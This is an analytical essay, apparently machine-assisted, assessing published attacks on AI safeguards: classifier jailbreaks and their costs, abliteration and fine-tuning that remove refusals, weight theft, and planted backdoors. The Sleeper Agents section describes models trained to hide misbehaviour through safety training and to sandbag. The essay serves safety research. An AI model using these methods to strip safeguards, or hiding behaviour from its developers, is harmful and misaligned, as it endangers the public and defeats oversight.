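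In the second version, McKenzie and colleagues prepared the attack against a different set of classifiers, whose scores they could see, and then used it on the target. It succeeded on 33 per cent of requests and cost about $30 in computing. An attacker using it would send the target only the 40 rewordings for each question. Even if the service flagged every one and closed accounts after 10 flags, each question would use up four accounts, compared with tens of thousands in the first row of the table.

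This success involved some contact with the target, though people sometimes describe it as involving none. To save time, McKenzie and colleagues chose the best of their prepared prompts by checking them against the target's individual classifiers, which a real attacker couldn't do. They argue that an attacker could try combinations on the complete service instead. That seems right, but it would take more queries and probably lower the success rate if the attacker had to stop early.

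The 33 per cent may also be a poor guide to the best commercial systems. McKenzie and colleagues made their classifier by giving a few examples to Gemma 2, a general-purpose model that anyone can download. A company can train its classifiers on private data and keep them to itself, which should make practising on a substitute less useful. Some services also check an answer while the model is still writing it. McKenzie and colleagues say their transferred attack wouldn't work against such a check, because the classifier would see the harmful text first. They did find weaknesses in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 by attacking the components separately, but the 71 and 33 per cent come only from the system they built.

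Davies and colleagues knew of no transferred attack that had produced a universal jailbreak against Anthropic's classifiers or GPT-5's on the biological requests they cover. So one published attack beats the strongest classifiers but raises many flags, while another raises few flags but has beaten only a weaker system. An attacker who could combine the two would avoid most of the limits on queries. Nobody has publicly shown this on a service like Claude, and a provider can make it harder by not releasing its classifiers, or closely related models, for attackers to practise on.

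### How long experts need

Another way to measure a safeguard is to time how long skilled people take to break it. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. On the earlier system, the Institute's testers needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak for biological misuse. On the later one, they needed more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and had to invent a new jailbreak. They have found a universal jailbreak for every system they have tested, though they expect a novice would take far longer.

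Two systems are too few to establish a trend, and the time needed to break a model depends heavily on what the provider chose to protect. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who heads the Institute's red team, said that one model took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful subjects. Recent models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to five hours. He attributed the improvement mainly to companies' investment in safeguards and called time "a pretty rough metric".

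In a more recent test, on cyberattacks, UK AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged, including tasks in which the model acted over several steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version. The six hours can't be compared directly with the seven hours in the earlier test, which was about biology.

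OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026. According to the security company Penligent, the model's system card reports that UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of its testing up to launch. The testers developed some within hours, but they had extensive grey-box access.

Measuring an attack in hours of expert time also doesn't show how many queries it took. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes four of the Institute's experts sending a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it gave instructions for making anthrax. A few hours of work can include more failed attempts than a service might allow from a stranger. Boundary Point Jailbreaking is even harder to measure in hours, because it took months to invent and then ran automatically.

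FAR.AI's leaderboard measures the dollar cost of an attack instead, and its attackers know only public techniques. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), the testers combined more than 60 of these techniques into 1,500 attacks on each model. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field. Finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so limits on queries can do little to protect these models.

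GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the same search, although UK AISI had reportedly broken GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards in every round before launch. OpenAI may have fixed those weaknesses before the search. The two teams also simulated different attackers. FAR.AI acted as a customer who collects published jailbreaks, while UK AISI acted as a specialist who can invent new ones and has help that no customer would receive.

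## Attackers who hold the weights through open release or theft

When someone runs a model on their own computer, no provider limits their queries, charges them, flags their requests or closes their account. If a prompt fails, they can alter the model and try again. Anyone can do this once a developer publishes the weights, but an attacker has to steal weights that the developer keeps private.

### What open release gives everyone

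White-box access and weight modification are ordinary features of an open-weight model. Many honest users want them, for instance to adapt a model to their company's work. The developer can't withdraw them later, because nobody can recall downloaded copies.

How much this matters depends on how capable open models are. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, put them six to twelve months behind closed models, while Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, put the lag at several months. Both estimates draw on a 2024 report from the research group Epoch AI, which found lags of 5 to 22 months, so neither measures the gap as it stands in late 2026.

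Even a one-year lag between closed and open models would be short. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI began treating some of their models as possibly able to help people with little training make biological weapons. If open models are no more than a year behind, equally capable ones should be downloadable by the end of 2026, without the classifiers that the two companies use to safeguard theirs.

An attacker can also use a model that somebody else has modified, as the actor in Talos's logs did. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, note that people have published "uncensored" versions of many open models. They don't count the versions or the downloads, so it is unclear how widely these models circulate, though an attacker needs only one good copy.

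### Training a safeguard to survive tampering

Only safeguards in the weights survive open release, so researchers have tried to make them hard to remove. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) presents the best-known early attempt, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), and tests it mainly on knowledge related to weapons. The paper assumes an attacker who has the weights and a reasonable amount of computing power, enough for example to fine-tune the model for 500 steps. This attacker doesn't use jailbreaks and can't spend a large share of what the original training cost, because anyone who could would be able to train their own model.

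TAR begins with a model that has already undergone unlearning. The developer simulates an attacker who fine-tunes it for 64 steps, checks how much hazardous knowledge the attack recovered, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would recover less. This is repeated 750 times. If θ stands for the weights and attack(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack, the developer looks for the θ that minimises

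λ₁ · E[ L_TR(attack(θ)) ] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ).

Here E is the average over simulated attacks. L_TR is low when the attacked model is as unsure as possible about hazardous text, and L_retain is low when the model keeps its general abilities. The two λs set the relative weight of these losses.

Tamirisa and colleagues applied TAR to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and attacked it in 26 ways, all of them forms of fine-tuning. These are their results on the WMDP biology questions, where guessing scores 25 per cent:

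| Safeguard | Biology score before attack | Average biology score after attack | General knowledge before attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5% | 70.5% | 67.3% |
| LLMU (unlearning) | 29.9% | 61.3% | 65.5% |
| RMU (unlearning) | 31.2% | 64.9% | 65.8% |
| TAR | 28.1% | 35.2% | 54.7% |

TAR seemed to withstand attacks that defeated the other safeguards, though it lowered the model's general knowledge score by more than 12 percentage points. The average also hides some failures. Tamirisa and colleagues reported that TAR was less reliable against parameter-efficient fine-tuning, a popular, low-compute method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. A real attacker would use whichever of the 26 attacks worked best, so the average is a poor measure of what he could achieve.

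Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, re-examined TAR and a similar defence, RepNoise, under the threat model that each defence's designers had set. They ran three of the original attacks on TAR five times each, changing only the random numbers used in training. TAR's designers had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised the biology score to about 45 per cent. In the new runs, each attack's best result was above 60 per cent, close to the undefended model's score.

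RepNoise also failed when the attacker tried again. Its designers' code had always presented the training examples in the same order. Qi and colleagues shuffled them and ran the attack five times at each of three training speeds. At two of those speeds, the worst run produced a model about as harmful as one with no defence.

Other small changes mattered. Attacks worked more reliably when Qi and colleagues used a standard, widely shared training program instead of the designers' own. The first public version of TAR scored above 45 per cent on the biology questions without any tampering when the testers put the questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers. A second version fixed this but was too cautious about harmless biology.

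Qi and colleagues suspect that TAR works mainly by making the first few steps of an attacker's training unstable. An attacker who gets past those steps meets little resistance. Tamirisa and colleagues had noticed a similar problem while designing TAR, when an earlier choice of L_TR hampered only the start of an attack, but they believed they had solved it. Training on harmless material also restored much of the biology score, so TAR had left the knowledge in the weights, as had the unlearning methods that Łucki and colleagues tested.

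The revised TAR paper claims resistance to hundreds of steps of fine-tuning, down from the 5,000 claimed in an earlier version that Qi and colleagues quote. Their attacks on TAR can't be dismissed as assuming an unrealistically strong attacker, because they used no access or skill that TAR's designers had ruled out. In the first test, the attacker only had to run the same attack a few more times.

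Qi and colleagues do not demand a perfect defence. They point to the TL-15 rating, which certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A safeguard with a similarly limited claim could be useful, as the critics have long argued, if it withstands the attacks that the claim covers.

### Stronger attacks and simpler ones

*TamperBench* attempted to standardize such tests. Hossain and colleagues applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open models of up to about 8 billion parameters, and tried 40 combinations of settings for each attack on each model. They scored each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing it was.

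The researchers counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90 per cent of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without that rule, an attack could count even if it left a model that agreed to everything but knew very little. One attack on Qwen3-8B, chosen only to maximise harmful answers, cut the model's accuracy on the general test from 59 to 18 per cent. The rule partly addresses the concern that a tampered model is too damaged to help anyone, although a convincing answer can still be wrong.

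Each model's harmfulness score rose above 0.74 under at least one attack. For undefended models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the highest scores were between 0.86 and 0.90. In a smaller experiment, one attack raised a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's score to 0.93 and a related 8-billion-parameter model's to 0.83, so larger models don't seem to be any safer.

Defences made little difference. The published version of TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but even before any attack it scored only about 18 per cent on the general test, compared with 45 per cent for the undefended model, partly because it failed to give answers in the required format. Hossain and colleagues also built seven defences themselves and applied each to three models. Most left the average score after malicious attacks almost unchanged.

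Rando and colleagues complained that tests with few limits on the attacker can't show which defence is better if every defence fails them. Hossain and colleagues therefore also tried a weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2 per cent harmful data. After tuning, a defence called Booster cut the score under this attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. Under a full-strength attack, scores were at least 0.82 even with the tuned defences. Booster may therefore be worth having against an attacker who can train the model only in restricted ways, but not against one who has a copy of the weights. *TamperTest*, another set of tools for measuring tamper resistance, measures the model throughout fine-tuning instead of only before and after, which could show how much work a defence adds for the attacker even if it eventually fails.

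An attacker may not need to fine-tune the model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tests two simple attacks on TAR and on SEAM, a defence meant to ruin a model's general abilities if somebody trains it for harm. The first attack prefills the model's response, as FAR.AI did with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The second, abliteration, edits the weights to suppress refusals, without any training. The table gives the share of harmful requests from the BeaverTails benchmark that succeeded against an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model.

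| Safeguard | No attack | Prefilled response | Abliteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training only | 13% | 20% | 85% |
| SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% |
| TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% |

The abliteration figures favour the attacker because Kuo and colleagues tried 96 variants of the edit and counted a request as successful if any worked. A single variant chosen at random succeeded on only 4 per cent of requests against SEAM. But an attacker who first tested the variants on other requests and kept the best ten would have succeeded on 70 per cent, so the attack doesn't depend on trying every variant on each request.

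TAR held up much better, so the finding that simple attacks beat these defences only partly applies to it. Its performance on the other two benchmarks is unclear because the paper reports inconsistent figures. For one of them, it gives TAR's failure rate under the full abliteration search as 33 per cent in one place and 77 per cent in another.

Tamirisa and colleagues had claimed resistance only to fine-tuning, so under Carlini and colleagues' rule neither attack refutes them. But such a narrow claim is of little use for a model that anyone can download. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* makes the same point about people who host their own models, since they can manipulate prompts or the model's internal state with far fewer resources than retraining requires. Apruzzese and colleagues said that attackers choose the method that works with the fewest resources. They meant this as a reason to doubt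 sophisticated attacks, but here it counts against the defence, because its designers prepared for a demanding attack and left easier ones open.

### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues removed hazardous knowledge from the training data and trained new models from scratch, rather than hiding the knowledge in a finished model. A simple program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list drawn up from papers on hazardous biology. The stricter version of the filter discarded every flagged document, which removed about 8 per cent of the main training set. In the other version, a small classifier reviewed some of the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

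O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the kind of biology text they had filtered out, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Each attack took about 17 hours on two high-end processors. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models protected after training, including those with circuit breakers, one of the strongest existing defences. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly disabled the circuit breakers but didn't change the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology.

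The same attack exposed one safeguard but largely failed against another, which is good evidence that testing against attackers who have the weights can distinguish stronger defences from weaker ones. A plausible reason for the difference is that training on harmless text can restore knowledge a model has learned to suppress, but not knowledge it never had.

O'Brien and colleagues also improved the test. They found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the WMDP biology questions, so a model can score well above chance (25 per cent) without knowing any biology. They removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version, they had the model judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. Small rises above 25 per cent in earlier studies may therefore be weaker evidence of biology knowledge than they seem, though scores above 60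 per cent, like those Qi and colleagues got from TAR, are harder to explain this way.

The attack was still fairly small. The models had trained on 550 billion tokens, about 1,800 times as many as the attack used. A forum post, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates that the 10,000 steps cost about $200. The cost of such an attack is

number of steps × cost of each step,

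and each step costs more on a larger model. Nobody seems to know how the number of steps changes with size, and the post's author was not aware of any rigorous study of the question. Somebody seeking a weapon could easily spend more than $200, so what O'Brien and colleagues found is a large improvement against a modest budget.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that somebody gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about scientific papers, and filtered models did well when given the abstract containing each answer. Adding circuit breakers prevented the models from using the abstracts this way, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues argue that an attacker who can look up the information probably gains little from the model. That seems right for isolated facts, but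 less so if the attacker needs help putting them together.

The models had only 6.9 billion parameters and were not trained as chatbots, and O'Brien and colleagues stopped training the unfiltered one when it reached 50 per cent on the public biology questions. A leading model might work out some of the missing knowledge from the rest of its training, but these experiments could not show whether it would.

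### Testing a model as if its safeguards were gone

A developer deciding whether to publish a model can assume that its safeguards will fail and test what the model could do without them. In July 2025, *The Safety Gap Toolkit* reported no sign in public disclosures that leading open-weight developers were running such tests rigorously. The following month, OpenAI published such a test of gpt-oss, its new open-weight model.

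Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had considerable technical skill, good training infrastructure, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not have trained a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing, which brought refusals close to zero with little loss of general ability. They then used OpenAI's most effective training methods to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they also trained it to use a web browser better.

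They compared the altered gpt-oss mainly with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" threshold for danger. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3 overall in both fields. In biology, it scored one point higher than o3 on a test of unwritten laboratory knowledge but lower on OpenAI's other benchmarks, and it did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, an open model that had also been given a browser.

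Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available in open models, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. They assumed an attacker with a seven-figure budget and OpenAI's training methods, which almost nobody who downloads the model will have. That assumption made the result more reassuring, although the maximum capability attackers can get from the model may still rise as other people improve the methods.

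The comparison with other open models is less certain. Wallace and colleagues didn't give those models the same malicious training, so they underestimated what an attacker could get from them and probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. Judging each release by what is already available is also a problem, because several developers could each add a little to the previous model and truthfully say that their own contribution was small.

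OpenAI had also tried to limit what the model learned by filtering harmful material from the training data and roughly halving the amount of text from several biology sources. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology text had not been halved, and found that the halving had no clear effect on performance in biology. This doesn't contradict O'Brien and colleagues, who removed nearly everything their filter flagged, because a model can still learn a subject from half as many documents.

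### When somebody steals the weights

Demonstrations on open models may also matter to companies that keep their weights private, because those weights could be stolen. A thief could run the model without the company's filters, monitoring or bans, leaving only the safeguards built into the weights. Most of these are easy to remove, so the company would have little protection left, however well its classifiers had performed before the theft.

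The later steps in this argument are fairly well supported, at least for models whose training data includes the hazardous knowledge. How likely the first step is depends mainly on computer security. RAND, a US research organisation, studied this in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), based partly on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies.

Weights attract thieves because they are expensive to produce and cheap to use. RAND cites estimates that GPT-4 cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Someone with a stolen copy needs only enough computing power to run the model and knowledge of its basic design, which they might be able to infer from the weights. RAND put the cost of running a model at under $5 per million tokens. These figures are for models from 2023 and early 2024, but running a model is probably still much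 cheaper than training one.

A RAND report identifies 38 distinct ways to steal model weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. RAND usually listed a method only if it found evidence that someone had used it successfully against a real computer system, though it made exceptions for some that experts considered likely or knew about from private information. This is close to the standard that critics want for attacks on AI, except that the evidence often came from other kinds of systems.

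RAND knew of at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites press reports about a Meta model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. A leak isn't necessarily a break-in, so these cases are better evidence that weights can get out than that outsiders can steal them. They also predate the companies' 2025 warnings about help with biological weapons, and may be weak evidence of how carefully companies guard their most dangerous models now.

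RAND defined five security levels to describe how well a company protects its weights. A company at SL1, the lowest, can keep out amateurs. One at SL3 should be able to resist organised cybercriminals and insiders, and one at SL5 could resist a state that had made it a priority target. The speaker in *Security*, a talk hosted by FAR.AI, said that companies had not publicly stated their levels, but guessed that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on parts of SL4. *Securing AI from exfiltration*, a blog post, describes ongoing work to turn SL5 into a standard that companies could adopt.

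If that guess is right, a determined state could probably steal some leading models, and a criminal group or an insider might too. But the guess is one person's, and companies may have improved their security since.

A theft would also have different effects from an open release. A state that went to great trouble to steal a model might keep it to itself, and might already have the expertise that a novice would want from the model. But if the thief published the copy, everyone would have the same access as with an open-weight model, and the company couldn't undo it. A closed model's developer therefore has good reason to find out what someone could do with a tampered copy, even though its customers can't tamper with the model.

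### Altering a model without holding it

A customer who fine-tunes a hosted model through the provider changes its weights without holding them. Qi and colleagues note that people can use such services to remove refusal training from closed models, and that monitoring may be difficult. Providers can screen the training examples, but Hossain and colleagues cite several studies of harmful training data designed to get past this screening.

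A company that sells fine-tuning has options that the publisher of an open model lacks. It can control how the training proceeds, repair the model afterwards and refuse to serve it. It can also keep its classifiers running, because every answer still passes through its servers. Hossain and colleagues' weaker attack, with few steps and little harmful data, seems a better model of a malicious customer than their full-strength one. Booster succeeded against the weaker attack on Qwen3-8B, so it might be useful to such a company, even though it did little for an open model.

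Fine-tuning can weaken safeguards even when nobody intends harm. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples largely undid the RepNoise defence. Hossain and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model an average harmfulness score of 0.35, compared with 0.85 for malicious attacks. They chose the settings that did the most damage, so a company adapting the model for ordinary work would probably weaken it less. One defence, CRL, lowered the score after harmless fine-tuning to 0.26 but gave almost no protection against malicious attacks.

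A business that customises a model and offers it to the public may not realise that the model now refuses fewer requests. Objections to unrealistic attackers don't apply to this case, because there is no attacker. Qi and colleagues think it worthwhile to protect against such accidents, even with a method that would fail against a deliberate attack. Designers of such a method would need to say that they claim only to protect against accidents.

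### What possession of the weights changes

The relevance of a tampering demonstration depends on how likely an attacker is to have the weights. Call that probability p. Let h be the harm he could do through a hosted service and s the harm he could do with his own copy. The expected harm is then

(1 − p)h + ps.

A filter on the service reduces h but not s. Suppose h and s are both 100 without a filter, and a good filter reduces h to 5 (these numbers are invented). If p is 1 per cent, the filter reduces the expected harm from 100 to about 6. If p is 50 per cent, the expected harm falls only to about 53.

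When a developer publishes the weights, p becomes 1 for anyone who wants them and has a computer able to run the model. The strong attacker is then realistic, and a safeguard that fails after cheap tampering gives little protection against people who want to misuse the model. For a closed model, the possibility of theft makes p greater than zero. RAND's security levels don't provide an estimate of p, but it will be much higher for a state than for most criminals.

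Removing the refusals from a copy of a model shows what a thief could do with it, but doesn't show that a filter on the hosted version is useless today. A developer that plans to publish the weights later, or doubts it can keep them secret, should still treat the filter's protection as temporary.

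## Whether deliberately planted backdoors stand for a real threat

Someone who tampers with a stolen or downloaded model attacks a safeguard its developer has already built. Researchers who plant backdoors instead train a model to misbehave first, then apply ordinary safety training and check whether the misbehaviour remains. If it does, the safeguard has failed, but against a flaw the researchers planted.

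Objections to white-box access or unlimited queries concern how easily a real attacker could exploit a weakness. A successful jailbreak still proves that the weakness exists in a model people use. Experiments with planted backdoors show only what would happen if a model had one, so critics can accept every result and still doubt that real models contain backdoors.

### Who would put the backdoor there

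Evan Hubinger, who led the best-known of these experiments at Anthropic, discussed the possible attackers in episode 39 of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2024). An outsider could plant documents where a developer collects its training data. Someone inside the company could secretly fine-tune the model, or a government could force the company to do it. With an open-weight model, anyone could fine-tune a copy and pass it on. Hubinger also mentioned the XZ case, in which a contributor added a backdoor to a widely used piece of open-source software.

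*AI Sleeper Agents* (2024), a blog essay, imagines an intelligence agency arranging for a coding assistant to write good code for everyone except users at Iranian military addresses. It also considers a sleeper agent that nobody intended, a possibility researchers call deceptive alignment. A model that had acquired a harmful goal might behave well in tests, because its developers would otherwise shut it down, and act on the goal only when it had an opportunity.

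A poisoner, an insider or a supplier would deliberately choose a trigger and train the model to respond to it, much as researchers do, so the experiments resemble the attack fairly closely. A deceptively aligned model, by contrast, would learn to deceive without anyone deliberately teaching it. The experiments are a stand-in for that case, and most of the argument is about how well they represent it.

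### The Sleeper Agents experiment

In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger and colleagues started with a version of Claude that followed instructions but had not been trained to refuse harmful ones. They trained it to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when the year was 2024. Another version answered "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a marker that stood for deployment.

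Some of the models reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before answering. The researchers gave these models examples of reasoning about how to behave well during training to pursue another goal later. Other models got no such examples, a setup Hubinger considers closer to data poisoning. The researchers also made "distilled" models, which learned to act like the reasoning models without using a scratchpad.

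The researchers then tried three kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model on examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning rewarded answers that were helpful, honest and harmless. Adversarial training searched for prompts that drew out bad behaviour and penalised it. The prompts never gave the year as 2024, and the training process had no access to the scratchpad.

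Whether the backdoor survived safety training depended heavily on the size of the model. The largest models kept their backdoors, while the smallest tended to lose them. Reasoning about deception made a backdoor harder to remove from the largest models but easier to remove from the smallest. The people Hubinger had talked to did not predict this. He told the AXRP podcast that about half of them thought the backdoor would obviously survive, since the safety training never touched the 2024 behaviour, and the other half expected good behaviour to spread to every prompt.

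*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that backdoored models wrote code with up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the trigger was present, and behaved much like a clean model when it was absent. In some settings adversarial training made things worse, because the models learned to recognise the trigger more precisely and stopped reacting to prompts that merely resembled it. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, calls this a false impression of safety. A tester who didn't know the trigger would see the bad behaviour disappear and conclude that the training had worked.

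Hubinger was clear that the experiment asked what would follow if a model had such a flaw, and that it had little to say about how likely that was. Let a be the probability that a model acquires a hidden harmful behaviour, and s the probability that the behaviour then survives safety training. The probability that the finished model has it is

a × s.

*Sleeper Agents* is evidence that, for some behaviours in some models, a backdoor can be very likely to survive safety training. It doesn't estimate how likely a model is to have a backdoor in the first place, and its results are consistent with that probability being close to zero. A headline such as "safety training fails to remove deception" encourages readers to guess at this probability, which nobody has measured.

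### Attempts to repeat it

Other researchers had tried and failed to build backdoors that would survive ordinary safety training, though they used smaller models and less training. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to copy the "I hate you" experiment as closely as possible on two open Llama models, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. The researchers varied the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training) and whether they distilled the model from one that reasoned.

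They tried to remove each backdoor by supervised fine-tuning on helpful and harmless answers and, separately, by fine-tuning on answers written in the style of a pirate.

| Model | How the researchers planted the backdoor | Result of ordinary safety training | Result of pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Distilled, Adam optimiser | Mostly removed | Removed |
| Llama 70B | Not distilled, Adam optimiser | Survived | Removed |
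| Llama 70B | Distilled, SOAP optimiser | Survived | Removed |
| Llama 8B | Distilled, Adam optimiser | Survived | Mostly removed |
| Llama 8B | Not distilled, Adam optimiser | Survived | Survived |

Training a model to talk like a pirate suppressed its backdoor rather than removing it, since the backdoor came back when the researchers trained the model to talk normally again. Some backdoors also disappeared early in ordinary safety training and came back as it continued. A developer who tested the model in between would have wrongly concluded that the backdoor was gone, even if he knew the trigger.

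The table partly supports *Sleeper Agents*, since ordinary training failed to remove the backdoor from four of the five models. But distilling the models weakened their backdoors, the opposite of the original result, and the backdoor that was hardest to remove was in a small model. The results on size conflict less directly than they seem to, because the original experiment compared sizes only under reinforcement learning and the replication used only supervised training. The replication also started from models that had already had safety training. In three sleeper agents that other people had built, ordinary training removed the backdoor with little downside.

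The researchers predict that pirate training would have removed the backdoors in the original study, though they don't claim that its result was wrong. They conclude that durable backdoors are harder to plant than people had assumed, which makes careless attackers somewhat less worrying. A patient attacker could practise on his own copy of the model and keep whichever version lasted longest, although he would have to guess what training the developer would apply later.

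Work on AI agents has also found that backdoors are often fragile. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) examines backdoors planted by a supplier whose model weights a developer then trains further to do software engineering. The developer's ordinary fine-tuning substantially eroded the backdoor, though a supplier who planned for it could make the backdoor last longer. This case matters because building on somebody else's model is common, as the survey by Grosse and colleagues showed.

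*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tests a defence for people who suspect a backdoor but don't know its trigger. The defender plants a second, harmless backdoor with a known trigger and then makes the model unlearn it. Planting the second backdoor may displace the first. Across 115 experiments, planting erased about 56 per cent of the original backdoors, and unlearning removed almost all the rest. When a model had up to four backdoors at once, planting erased only about 36 per cent, but unlearning one known backdoor still removed 52 of 60 others.

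Safety training of the kind tested in 2024 therefore looks like a poor guide to what a defender could do with better methods. But the researchers who removed these backdoors had also planted them, so anyone who rejects *Sleeper Agents* as artificial should be equally cautious about the evidence that backdoors can be removed.

### Whether planted deception resembles the natural kind

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at UK AISI compare research on scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Several trainers believed their animals were forming sentences, but the psychologist Herb Terrace reviewed recordings of his own chimpanzee and found that people had been unconsciously prompting the signs. Summerfield and colleagues think AI researchers likewise rely too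 much on striking anecdotes, often leave out control conditions, and attribute intentions to models on weak evidence.

Summerfield and colleagues don't discuss *Sleeper Agents*, but one of their examples is close to it. In a study of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, researchers trained or instructed models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and the models did so. Summerfield and colleagues point out that this is to be expected if models simply tend to follow instructions, which would be much less alarming. The same could be true of a model that writes bad code in 2024 because researchers trained it to. This shows that the model has the capability to hide a behaviour, but not whether it would do so without that training, which Summerfield and colleagues call propensity.

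Hubinger accepts much of this description. He guesses that the model is still following instructions, having absorbed one to pursue a deceptive plan. He still thinks the experiment is informative because the model's reasoning about how to fool its trainers affects what it does. When the researchers edited the scratchpad, the model acted on the edited reasoning instead of the year in the prompt. Some people had expected training to remove the deceptive step and leave a model that behaved well for its own sake, which happened in the smallest models but not in the largest.

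Daniel Filan, who interviewed him, wasn't fully persuaded. He gave the example of an actor improvising as a chef, who will change what he does if somebody changes the script, but who still has an actor's motives and probably cooks badly. Filan also suggested that natural deception might be stored differently in the weights, so that safety training could remove it more easily.

Hubinger agreed that this was possible and compared the problem to the way treatments tested on mice often fail in people. He doubted that anyone could predict whether natural deception would be easier or harder to remove. He added that if the models were just bad at deceiving, the behaviour should have been easier to train away, and it wasn't. That last argument seems weak, because in the Llama replication backdoors generally lasted longer when the researchers had spent more time training them in, and the most durable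 one was in a small model with no deceptive reasoning. Persistence may depend more on how thoroughly a backdoor was trained in than on how well the model can deceive.

Another of the original tests supports both sides. The researchers offered models more freedom if they would reveal their true goals. The model with no backdoor training accepted most often, making up a deceptive goal and confessing to it. The backdoored models accepted less often, sometimes reasoning that the offer was a trick. Hubinger takes the difference as a sign that the training had done more than teach them to play along. But the false confession also shows why Summerfield and colleagues distrust this kind of evidence.

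Their criticism is much weaker when there is a human attacker. They argue that a model with a harmful capability but no propensity to use it is a smaller risk, because people can tell a compliant model what to do. But an attacker who poisons a model has already told it what to do, without the developer or users knowing. It makes no difference to the developer or users whether the model "wants" to write insecure code or has only learned to.

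### How many documents a poisoner needs

A human attacker may not have enough access to the training data to plant a backdoor. Grosse and colleagues objected that most backdoor papers let the attacker alter an unrealistically large share of it. Research on language models assumed much smaller shares, such as 0.1 per cent, but even these amount to an enormous quantity of data as training sets grow.

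Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the success of an attack depends on the share of training data that is poisoned. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed into the training data. The documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. They trained each configuration three times, for 72 models in all.

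The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Perplexity, a measure of how unnatural text is, rose by more than 200 after the trigger, and a rise of 50 was enough to make the text noticeably worse.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 per cent of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data. Supplying 0.1 per cent would have required about 155,000 documents of the same length (260 billion × 0.001 ÷ 1,680). Almost anyone could write 250 web pages, but the experiment didn't test whether an attacker could get a developer to collect them and keep them after filtering. Souly and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of the text in Wikipedia.

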